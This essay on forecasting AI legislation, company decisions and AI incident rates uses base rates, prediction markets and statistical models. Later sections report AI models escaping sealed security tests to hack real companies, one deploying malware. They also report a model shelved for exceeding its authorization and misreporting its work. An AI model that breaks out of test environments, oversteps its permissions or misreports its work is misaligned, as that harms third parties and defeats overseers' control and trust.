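*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) used over a million bills from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., to predict which would reach a vote or pass in their first chamber, a lower threshold than becoming law. In the average state, 41% of bills met it. Rates ranged from under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts to 75% in Colorado and Arkansas, so the study used a separate model for each chamber.

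| Forecast | Right calls | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common outcome | 68% | 55% |
| Model, at introduction | 86% | 73% |
| Model, with later legislative events | 94% | 85% |

The last column converts the study's log loss, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The committee and the sponsor were better predictors than the words in the title and description. The test is easier than Nay's because the researchers randomly split bills from the same years into training and test sets.

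*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, models 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 in two stages, first whether a bill gets a floor vote and then whether it becomes law. It identifies referral to a specialist committee as the main barrier to a floor vote, and bipartisan support as the decisive factor after that.

The two stages matter for forecasting because the same fact changes a bill's chances more at the later stage. Suppose 30% of AI bills get a floor vote and 40% of those become law, for an overall rate of 12%. If support from both parties raises the second figure to 60%, it raises a bill's chance of becoming law from 12% to 18% in committee and from 40% to 60% on the floor.

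Bipartisan support may be less necessary than this implies. Babwah Brennen found that only 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties. But that figure leaves out the bills that failed, so it can't show whether bipartisan bills pass more often.

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a federal study by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, tested 12 features to see which predict that a bill will stall. Only the number of sponsors had a statistically significant effect, and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The abstract lists this as a main result, but the p-value is 0.027, and the usual correction for testing 12 features requires a value below about 0.004. This evidence is too weak to justify lowering a bill's odds because it has gained cosponsors. Only three of the 150 bills passed, which is too few for any model to learn much about what makes a federal AI bill succeed.

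### Four decisions about AI law

Individual decisions test how well people and base rates predict the cases that planners worry about most. The RAISE Act has the clearest record of dated probabilities. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that the law requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The bill became law, and the 86% base rate from Hochul's veto record was closer to that outcome than Manifold's 49% or Good Judgment Open's 31%. Both crowds gave too much weight to the lobbying against the bill.

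The same reasoning would have done badly on California's SB 1047, which would have set safety duties for developers of the largest models. The legislature sent the bill to Newsom at the end of August 2024. If he vetoes bills about as often as Hochul does, the base rate of enactment was again about 86%. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.74.

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom warned at a technology conference that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source AI. A forecaster who thought such a remark five times as likely before a veto as before a signature would have lowered the probability of a signature from 86% to 55%. That is still on the wrong side of 50%, but it scores 0.30 instead of 0.74.

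Four safety bills of this kind have reached a governor, and three became law, one each in California, New York and Illinois. Forecasting 86% for each bill would have earned an average Brier score of 0.20, a little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. So the general record of governors' signatures has been a usable guide to these bills, though the one bill that failed accounts for nearly all of the forecast's error.

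The chance that a bill passes can differ greatly from the chance that a particular provision in it becomes law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, and the party's leaders were determined to pass it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, and Trump signed the bill on July 4, so a forecast that the bill would pass would have been right about the bill but not about the moratorium.

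In such a case, the forecaster needs to know how often a disputed provision survives to the final text. Neither the 2% rate for stand-alone bills nor the much higher rate for leadership budget bills measures this, and nobody appears to keep that count for AI. People who could count votes among Republican senators had better evidence, since several of those senators came from states with their own AI laws to protect.

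A second attempt to override state laws also failed, as the Institute for Family Studies (2026) noted in April. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) judged in its August review of state laws that Congress was unlikely to override them soon. Two failures are too few for a useful base rate, but they show that the opposition wasn't limited to one bill.

The European Union's delay of its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, is the case where counting would have worked best. The rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. In July 2025 a European Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At the end of April 2026, the law firm Orrick was still advising companies on how the proposal might affect them. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline.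 According to the National Law Review, it moved the dates to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

A forecaster who saw the November proposal could have looked at earlier cases in which the Commission asked to postpone EU rules shortly before they applied:

- medical devices, in 2020 and again in 2023
- deforestation, in 2024 and again in 2025
- company reports on sustainability, in 2025

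The EU adopted all five delays in time. A common formula for small samples adds one success and one failure, which gives an estimate of 6/7, or 86%, for the next delay. That may be too high because delays that succeeded are easier to remember than proposals that died, so a careful forecaster would search the official record for failures. Still, the pattern has a solid explanation. When companies aren't ready and the deadline is fixed, governments that disagree about the details have a strong motive to agree on a later date.

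The same record is of little use for a forecast made in July 2025, before the Commission had proposed anything. Forecasters then had to estimate whether the Commission would reverse a public position, and the best evidence was the pressure from companies and member governments, which takes judgment to weigh.

### A federal bill, stage by stage

In December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before members of Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

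A forecast of whether the MONITOR Act will become law first needs a deadline. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that hasn't passed by then dies. The chance that the act becomes law by then is well under 1%, so a more useful question is whether Congress will enact it by the end of 2028, assuming that Schiff reintroduces it.

The base rate for that question is between 2% and 4% at introduction and rises as a bill advances. Of the 172,000 federal bills that Eidelman and colleagues collected, 23,000 (13%) got a floor vote or passed their first chamber. If 3.6% of all bills become law, as in Nay's data, then about 27% of those that get this far do. This is approximate because the two datasets cover different years. Joe Biden vetoed 13 of the about 650 bills that reached him as president, so 98% became law.

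The next table shows how much judgment can change the forecasts these rates imply. It assumes that, after reading about the bill, one forecaster divides the odds implied by the base rate by three and another multiplies them by three.

| Stage | Base rate | Odds three times lower | Odds three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 3.6% | 1% | 10% |
| Reached the floor | 27% | 11% | 53% |
| Sent to the president | 98% | 94% | 99% |

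When a bill is introduced, the two forecasters put its chance of passage at 1% and 10%. That is a large relative difference, but for most purposes a planner would do the same thing at either number, so a panel at this stage is mostly a waste of money. When the bill reaches the floor, the same disagreement is between 11% and 53%, and an agency deciding whether to hire staff would want to know who is right. A panel or a market is worth consulting at this stage, when traders are also likely to take an interest.

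Some facts about the MONITOR Act favor the lower odds. Its sponsor's party may not control the Senate. Transformer reports that the bill would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the Trump administration wants a federal standard that overrides them. But the bill could also pass as part of a larger one. A panel might think there is a 10% chance that party leaders will put a version of it into the defense bill that Congress passes every year, and a 50% chance that the provision then survives. This route would add 5 percentage points, more than the base rate for stand-alone bills. Both numbers are judgments, and the fate of the moratorium is a reason to keep the second one modest.

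If nothing happens, the forecast should fall as the deadline approaches. For an event that is equally likely in any month, a good forecast falls in roughly a straight line from the base rate to zero, a pattern one reader of Astral Codex Ten complained about in many of the previous year's forecasts. A 4% chance over two years becomes about 2% after one uneventful year. Forecasts for bills should fall more slowly, because Congress passes a large share of its laws in its last weeks, much of it by putting smaller bills into big ones. A forecaster who had cut the chance to almost nothing by November 2028 would have done so just before passage was most likely.

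The 98% rate at the final stage comes almost entirely from bills that the president was willing to sign, because Congress seldom sends presidents bills they have openly opposed. If Congress did pass the MONITOR Act against the administration's wishes, the president's statements would be much better evidence than this rate, as Newsom's were on SB 1047.

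## Decisions of AI companies

An AI company can cancel a model or stop a training run after a private meeting, and outsiders may first hear of it from a newspaper, whereas a bill like the MONITOR Act goes through committees and votes that anyone can follow. Forecasts of company decisions rely on three kinds of record. The first is model releases and safety documents, which companies publish every few months and forecasters can count. The second is whether companies keep their promises to governments, which researchers have started to score. The third is decisions that may come only once in a company's history, such as halting training, listing on the stock market or replacing the chief executive.

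### Release dates

OpenAI releases models often enough to fill a short table. This one leaves out cheaper variants and GPT-5.3, which began as a coding model.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 | 133 for the two |

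OpenAI made six releases in the 392 days after GPT-5, or one every 65 days. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one release in the 90 days of the first quarter of 2027 is 1 − e^(−90/65), or 75%. This is probably too low, because the model treats a release as equally likely on every day, including the day after the last one. Companies space their releases out, so long gaps are rarer than the formula assumes. OpenAI released a main model in each of the five quarters from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, the latest being GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Adding one success and one failure to that record gives 6/7, or 86%.

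Five quarters is a small sample, and going further back doesn't help much because OpenAI used to work differently. About 33 months separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, and 29 separated GPT-4 from GPT-5. A forecaster who averaged those gaps in August 2025 would have expected GPT-6 in March 2028, 18 months too late. The process changed again in 2026, when OpenAI began putting new models through an alignment evaluation that can block them even from internal use, which adds another possible cause of delay.

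Adding data from other companies helps less than it seems to, because companies time their releases in response to one another. If four companies each made six releases, and the timing within each group of four (one release from each company) had a correlation of 0.5, the 24 releases would provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

Traders can use hints that a table of intervals leaves out. In mid-May 2026, traders on Polymarket's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by...?* put the chance at 17% by May 31 and 83% by June 30. The four intervals then on record, counted from GPT-5.5, gave 25% and 50%. Four intervals can only give estimates in steps of 25 points, and the traders evidently saw a reason to expect a release in June specifically. But they had staked only about $10,000 in total.

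The betting on Astra was heavier. OpenAI described Astra as its next major model on August 1, and Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) showed these prices on August 14, by which time traders had staked about $161,000:

| Public release by | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31 | 13% | No | 0.02 |
| September 15 | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| September 30 | 78% | Yes | 0.05 |
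| October 31 | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |

Interpolating between the rows gives a median date of about September 19 for the traders' forecast. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI opened the model to selected organizations on September 3, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The traders' median was therefore roughly two weeks late, which is a respectable result, but the four rows are a single forecast about one event.

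The traders were also right not to overreact to bad news. On August 7 OpenAI said it had slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. According to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the price for a release by September 30 was still about 72% in mid-August, compared with 78% in July for a similar contract on GPT-6.

By September 2, the remaining doubt was about the model's name. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) noted that Kalshi traders priced the release of "Astra" before October 1 at 98 to 99 cents and the release of "a model called GPT-6 or greater" at 87 to 89 cents. A planner who cares about what the model can do should use the first price, because the second also reflects traders' guesses about what the model will be called.

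Some markets on AI release dates have almost no trading. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026), which opened on September 4, gave a 29% chance that version 6.1 or later would be released by October 31 and a 74% chance by the end of the year. Both prices were on the right side of 50%, since OpenAI cancelled version 6.1 and released 6.2 in November. But traders had staked only one dollar, so the prices were little more than opening quotes.

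Other contracts are bets on which company will have the best model at the end of a month. Nobody appears to have scored these contracts systematically, and the benchmark would be a forecast that the leader stays the same. If the lead had changed hands three times in the past year, a Poisson model would give a 22% chance of another change within a month, so naming the current leader would be right most of the time.

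Leading companies nearly always publish safety documents for their releases, which seems to make these documents easier to forecast, but the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The base rate is therefore lower for a safety document appearing on release day than for one appearing eventually, and both rates depend on who decides which models need one.

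### Voluntary commitments

Since 2023, sixteen companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and model security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies with a rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

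OpenAI's 83% is the share of rubric points it earned for past conduct, not the chance that it will keep its next promise. A company scores badly if it protects its models well but says nothing about it, so the rubric partly measures openness. The commitments are also vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor them, so the scorers must decide what counts as keeping one.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit the following February. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve with a published framework. That is 60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. All six Frontier Model Forum members are among the twelve, so 60% is too low a starting point for a regulator who mostly deals with the largest developers.

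These rates are probably better at predicting which companies will comply than how often they will. The same six companies do well on both counts, and they have the staff and public attention that make compliance likely. Testing this properly would take a second round of scores from the same rubric, to see whether the companies' ranking holds. But a rate based on publishing documents, which takes little effort, shouldn't be applied to promises that would require a company to give up a product launch.

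Companies can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A forecaster might therefore correctly predict that OpenAI will follow its policy and still be wrong about what it will do. Some voluntary promises are becoming law in California and the EU, which should raise compliance above any level recorded for voluntary promises.

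### Stock listings and chief executives

Leaning toward "no" is sensible when forecasting a one-off decision. Metaculus found that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest between professionals and bots resolved No. But some decisions that are rare among AI companies are more common elsewhere.

Thousands of companies have filed to list their shares in the United States. *Second Time Lucky?* (Dunbar and Foerster, 2008) found that about one filing in five ended in withdrawal, so a company that has filed has roughly an 80% chance of completing the listing. Before a filing, the forecast depends on the company's intentions and market conditions. In June 2026, traders gave a 52% chance that OpenAI would not list by the end of the year, according to Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, a page on a site that tracks prediction markets, but they had traded only $549 in the previous day. By November,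 the betting on Anthropic had moved on to the size of its listing, and traders in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 66% chance of a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion.

Changes of chief executive also have a good reference class. Roughly one in ten large American companies replaces its chief executive in a typical year, or 2 to 3% per quarter. Founders who run their companies tend to last longer, so for them that rate is an upper limit in a quarter with no sign of trouble. The reference class would not have helped forecasters predict that OpenAI's board would fire Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days and was still chief executive on December 31, so a forecaster could have been right that he would finish the year in the post and wrong about whether the board would fire him.

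### Pauses and shelved models

Ordinary business records are little help in forecasting whether AI companies will pause training for safety reasons, and forecasts of a pause have depended heavily on what counts as one. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which required a halt to all training runs above a certain size before 2026, stood at 2.5% in mid-2025. That forecast was down to 0.1% by late 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), and the year ended with no such halt.

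Kalshi's contract was much looser. Under its official terms, *AIPAUSE*, it pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* records a trader's complaint from January 2026 that companies do this routinely. If so, the price should have been near 100%, but it was 13% around June 8, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*.

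The next month, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, and OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said the breach had forced a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This pause fits Kalshi's payout rule, so the 13% price would have a Brier score of 0.76. The traders either overlooked how broad the rule was or expected that The New York Times, which Kalshi used to verify the outcome, would not call anything a pause.

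Manifold's small play-money market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* came closer. It was at 25% in May, and its rules count a delayed product as a pause. But the rules only cover companies with a market capitalization above $100 billion or revenue above $50 billion, which left out OpenAI because it was not publicly traded.

After July, pauses became common. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Within about two weeks, Anthropic was making what Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described to Fortune as "temporary pace changes", so its public statement had been a poor guide to what it would do even within a month.

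OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorization and on telling users accurately what work it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

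The only public forecast of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was a contract with one dollar in it, too little to be useful. Extending recent trends would have wrongly predicted a release. OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and its safety test results had been improving. One test measures whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, then failed OpenAI's standard on much the same behavior.

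Counting earlier cancellations wouldn't have solved the problem. Companies have little reason to announce models they drop, so most known cases were leaked, and outsiders don't know how many releases were planned. An outside panel could at least have asked what share of internal models pass the new safety evaluations, but only the companies have that figure.

Polymarket offered something like a forecast of Anthropic's delay. On October 10, its traders put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). A crude count of past slowdowns gives a lower probability. Anthropic had slowed down once in the roughly twelve weeks since the July breach, which implies a 1 − e^(−3/12), or 22%, chance of another slowdown in the remaining three weeks.

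On November 30, a month after the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The traders were right about the company and roughly right about the kind of act, but they expected it too early. It is debatable whether this was a pause, since smaller-scale research continued. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay, so a forecaster who had learned from OpenAI's July pause to wait for a security breach would not have predicted it.

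The rate of such decisions before July 2026 was therefore of little use afterward, and the rate since then covers only a few months of unusual alarm. For a question about the next quarter, it seems best to start with the recent rate, lower it considerably, and spend most of the effort on determining exactly what the question counts.

### Inside information

Dozens of employees often know a release date or a cancellation while the public is still uncertain about it. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN making the same point about questions on campaign speeches and endorsements, which staff can answer in advance.

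*FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading in June 2026 after he won more than $1 million on Polymarket, allegedly with the help of company search data. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. No prosecution over a bet on a model's release date appears to be public.

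Insiders' trades make the price more accurate, as a model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom (1985) shows. Suppose a dealer thinks a release this month is 50% likely and knows that one in five traders is an insider who knows whether it will happen. The others are equally likely to buy or sell. If the release is coming, 60% of orders will be purchases, and if it isn't, 40% will be. A purchase therefore raises the dealer's estimate from 50% to 60%, and a sale lowers it to 40%. After five purchases in a row, the estimate is 88%, even though the dealer has heard no news.

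To avoid losing money, the dealer has to sell at 60 cents and buy at 40. Ordinary traders then pay ten cents more than the contract is worth to them, and that money goes to the insiders. If half the traders were insiders, the prices would be 75 and 25 cents, and most ordinary traders would leave. Insiders can thus make a market more accurate in the short run but later cause trading to collapse.

Kalshi bars people with material non-public information from trading its pause contract. It also bars employees of the organizations it uses as sources, which include the four AI companies and The New York Times. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes a wider effort by the platforms to curb insider trading. If the bans work, planners should expect prices on company decisions to be somewhat less accurate, but that may be worth accepting. Prices can also reveal information an organization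 needs to keep secret. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) makes this argument about military operations.

A sudden jump in a prediction market's price is evidence that somebody may know something. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026), published the day the model came out, describes how the price on GPT-5.5 appearing by April 23 rose from 64% to 93% within a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Anyone could see the leak, so the jump didn't require an insider. In a thin market, however, a single buyer with a few hundred dollars can produce the same jump by guessing or bluffing.

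Insiders can be wrong too. An OpenAI employee who knew in early September that GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for release in October, and bet on it, would have lost the money. Knowing that a company plans a release is weaker evidence than knowing it has decided on one, especially when safety tests can still stop the release.

### Forecasts that change the decision

A company's leaders can read a forecast about themselves and respond to it, whereas bills are decided by hundreds of legislators, few of whom look at prediction markets. After a market priced an Anthropic pause at 40%, 24/7 Wall St. told investors in chips and data centers that the probability was too high to ignore. Nervous investors might press a company to promise that training will continue, and the forecast would then make a pause less likely. A high price could also reassure a company's rivals that it was about to slow down. If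 they then felt able to slow down as well, pausing would put the company at less of a disadvantage, and the forecast would help bring about the pause.

Suppose the chance of a pause would be 40% if nobody published a forecast, and that investor pressure lowers it by six points for every ten points of published probability. If the published forecast is *p*, the true chance is then:

0.40 − 0.6*p*

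If the chance of an event after a forecast *p* is published is 0.40 − 0.6*p*, publishing 40% lowers the chance to 16% because people believe the forecast. Only a forecast of 25% stays accurate after publication. If publication has a reassuring effect, the formula might instead be 0.10 + 0.5*p*, and the stable forecast is 20%.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that there is a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it, as long as their reaction changes continuously with the forecast. If the reaction is abrupt, there may be no such forecast. For example, if a company would pause whenever the published chance of a pause was below 50% and carry on otherwise, every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

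Markets have a further problem, because the people making the decisions can hold contracts on them. The total on Kalshi's pause contract, about $27,000 by February 2026, is trivial to a company that spends billions on computing, but not to an engineer whose safety sign-off could come this week or next.

There seems to be no documented case of a forecast changing an AI company's decision, and at these stakes the effect is probably small. It would grow if governments began to act on market prices. A regulator estimating whether a company will pause can avoid most of this problem by asking a panel in private and not publishing the answer until the company has decided.

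## How often AI incidents occur

OpenAI paused training in July 2026 because its models had broken into another company's servers. Regulators who want to anticipate such events, or the far more common scams and chatbot errors, have to work from incomplete records, because companies seldom announce their own failures and public lists of incidents depend mostly on journalists.

### The records and their totals

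The AI Incident Database, an open archive launched in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit news coverage, and human editors decide what qualifies and merge reports of the same event into one entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the database's totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents reported in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models read clusters of news stories and sort them into incidents, which did harm, and hazards, which could plausibly do so. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged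 326 a month over six months. At that average, it would record about 3,900 a year, eleven times the AI Incident Database's total.

Counting hazards along with incidents makes the total much larger but much less meaningful. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 16,133 incidents and hazards by the end of June 2026. One of the hazards was a system that watches for drowning swimmers in German pools, though the system had not harmed anyone.

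Counts for the same year can differ even when they come from the same database. TechRound reported that the news site Cybernews had counted 346 incidents for 2025, while the AI Index gives 362 from the same database. The database's editors keep adding old cases, so the totals for past years change. A question about "the number of AI incidents in 2026" therefore has to specify the database and the date on which the count will be checked.

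New laws require companies to report AI incidents, but the public can't see the reports yet. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report them to national authorities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. The EU has delayed its high-risk rules, which presumably postpones most of the reports to national authorities.

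In California, developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, possibly with parts removed. From 2027, the state must publish an anonymized summary each year.

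| Record | What counts | Who reports | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm | Anyone, subject to human editors | 362 for 2025 |
| OECD monitor, incidents only | Actual harm | Language models sorting news | About 326 a month |
| OECD monitor, with hazards | Actual or plausible harm | Language models sorting news | About 16,133 by June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Providers and some deployers | Not public |
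| California's AI law | Critical safety incidents | Frontier developers and the public | First summary due in 2027 |

### Why the count rises

The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The AI Incident Database's total grew 1.55-fold from 2024 to 2025. Depending on what happened to use and reporting, that growth is compatible with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous:

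| Change in use | Change in share reported | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Up 55% |
| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Up by a quarter | Down 38% |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% |

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, attributed the rise partly to more media scrutiny of AI, according to Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. The count also depends on the editors' own searches. The database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. In the spring, Atherton was searching Balkan news sites for cases the database had missed, and the summer batch includes a group of cases from Kosovo that he found by reading its local press backward in time. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Only about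 a third of the first 122 entries in the summer batch concern events dated May to July 2026.

One way to correct incident counts for growing news coverage of AI is to divide them by the total amount of AI news. The OECD says on its site that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In an earlier presentation, the OECD team reported that the share was stable while the number of incidents rose. This share doesn't measure harm per use, because a wave of stories about AI investments would lower it without making anyone safer.

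Dividing incidents by use gives a more useful measure than a raw count, and self-driving cars are the best example. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report their collisions and the miles they drive. If collisions doubled from 50 to 100 a year while mileage quadrupled, the rate per mile would have halved, but a regulator who saw only the collisions would wrongly conclude that the cars had become less safe. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database. It concluded that a statistical model fed with media reports couldn't determine by itself whether a risk was growing or under control. It recommends that domain experts make that judgment with the model's help, much as health agencies declare the phase of an epidemic.

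Most AI systems have no published measure of use comparable to miles driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, builds an index of incidents from several sources, including the AI Incident Database and companies' disclosures of misuse, and finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. It also says that underreporting has probably grown as AI has become routine. Growing underreporting would lower the measured rate even if AI were no safer, so the result is weak evidence of improvement.

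Mengesha and colleagues try to define the denominator of an incident rate by requiring each question to take the form "among these subjects, exposed in this way, how many events per period?" They applied this form to conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and an AI system encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. This count understated the increase because three of the 2025 entries summarize many cases. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

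The trend in harm per use between two years depends on four estimates, the harm and the use in each year. If each is uncertain by a factor of *u* in either direction and the errors are independent, the trend is uncertain by a factor of *u*². If each estimate is accurate to within a factor of two, harm per use would have to change more than fourfold before anyone could be confident of the direction.

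### From a rate to a probability

Suppose a regulator has defined "serious incident" and found an average of four a year, or one per quarter. Under the Poisson model described earlier, the chance of at least one in the next three months is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

Unlike the Poisson model, the negative binomial model lets the rate vary, so that most quarters are quiet and a few are very busy. With a mean of *μ* events per quarter and a dispersion of *k*, the chance of no events is:

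(*k*/(*k* + *μ*))^*k*

For *μ* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the chance of no incidents is (0.5/1.5)^0.5, or 58%, so the chance of at least one is 42%. A smaller *k* means more clustering. Some software reports the inverse of *k*, and reading 0.5 that way would put the chance of at least one incident at 56%, so a forecaster should check which version a program uses.

| Incidents in the quarter | Poisson | Clustered, *k* = 0.5 |
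|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 58% |
| One | 37% | 19% |
| Two | 18% | 10% |
| Three or more | 8% | 13% |

Both columns average one incident per quarter, but the clustered model makes quiet quarters and crises more likely. It gives an 8% chance of four or more incidents in a quarter, compared with 2% for the Poisson model. An agency that hires for the average quarter would be idle most of the time and overwhelmed in a crisis.

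In the clustered model, the chance of at least one incident in a full year depends on how long periods of frequent incidents last. It is 89% if each quarter's rate is independent of the last, and 67% if the rate stays high or low for the whole year. The Poisson model gives 98%.

A forecaster can estimate *k* from past counts as *μ*²/(*s*² − *μ*), where *μ* is their mean and *s*² is their variance. Suppose eight quarters had 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 5, 0 and 2 incidents. The mean is 1 and the variance is 3.14, so *k* is about 0.47. The variance exceeds the mean almost entirely because of the quarter with five incidents, and eight quarters are too few to give more than a rough estimate of *k*.

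Some series cluster much less. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database over 128 months, with none in 57% of the months. A Poisson model with that average predicts 56% empty months, and the clustered model with *k* = 0.5 predicts 68%. The Poisson model is adequate for predicting the share of empty months, but that share doesn't show how bad the worst months were.

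### The security-test break-ins of 2026

Break-ins by AI models during security tests came close together. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's servers, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked three other organizations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the earliest cases dated from April and that two of the victims hadn't noticed. Anthropic's models had been playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which a hacker tries to retrieve a secret from another machine, on networks that should have been sealed off from the internet. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reported that one model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

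In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed a case. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. By then Anthropic's total had reached four. The burst can be counted as four disclosing companies or about nine break-ins.

These events were not independent. The companies ran similar tests, so a similar weakness could let several models escape. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records, so even if the break-ins had been spread evenly from April onward, the public would still have learned of them all within a few weeks.

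In early July, a forecaster counting public cases of this kind would apparently have found none and might have put the rate near zero, although at least one had already happened. By September, the same method would have given a rate of about one a week. That forecast would also have been poor, because the companies now had good reason to check that their test networks were sealed. A panel that knew how the companies ran these tests could have improved on both estimates.

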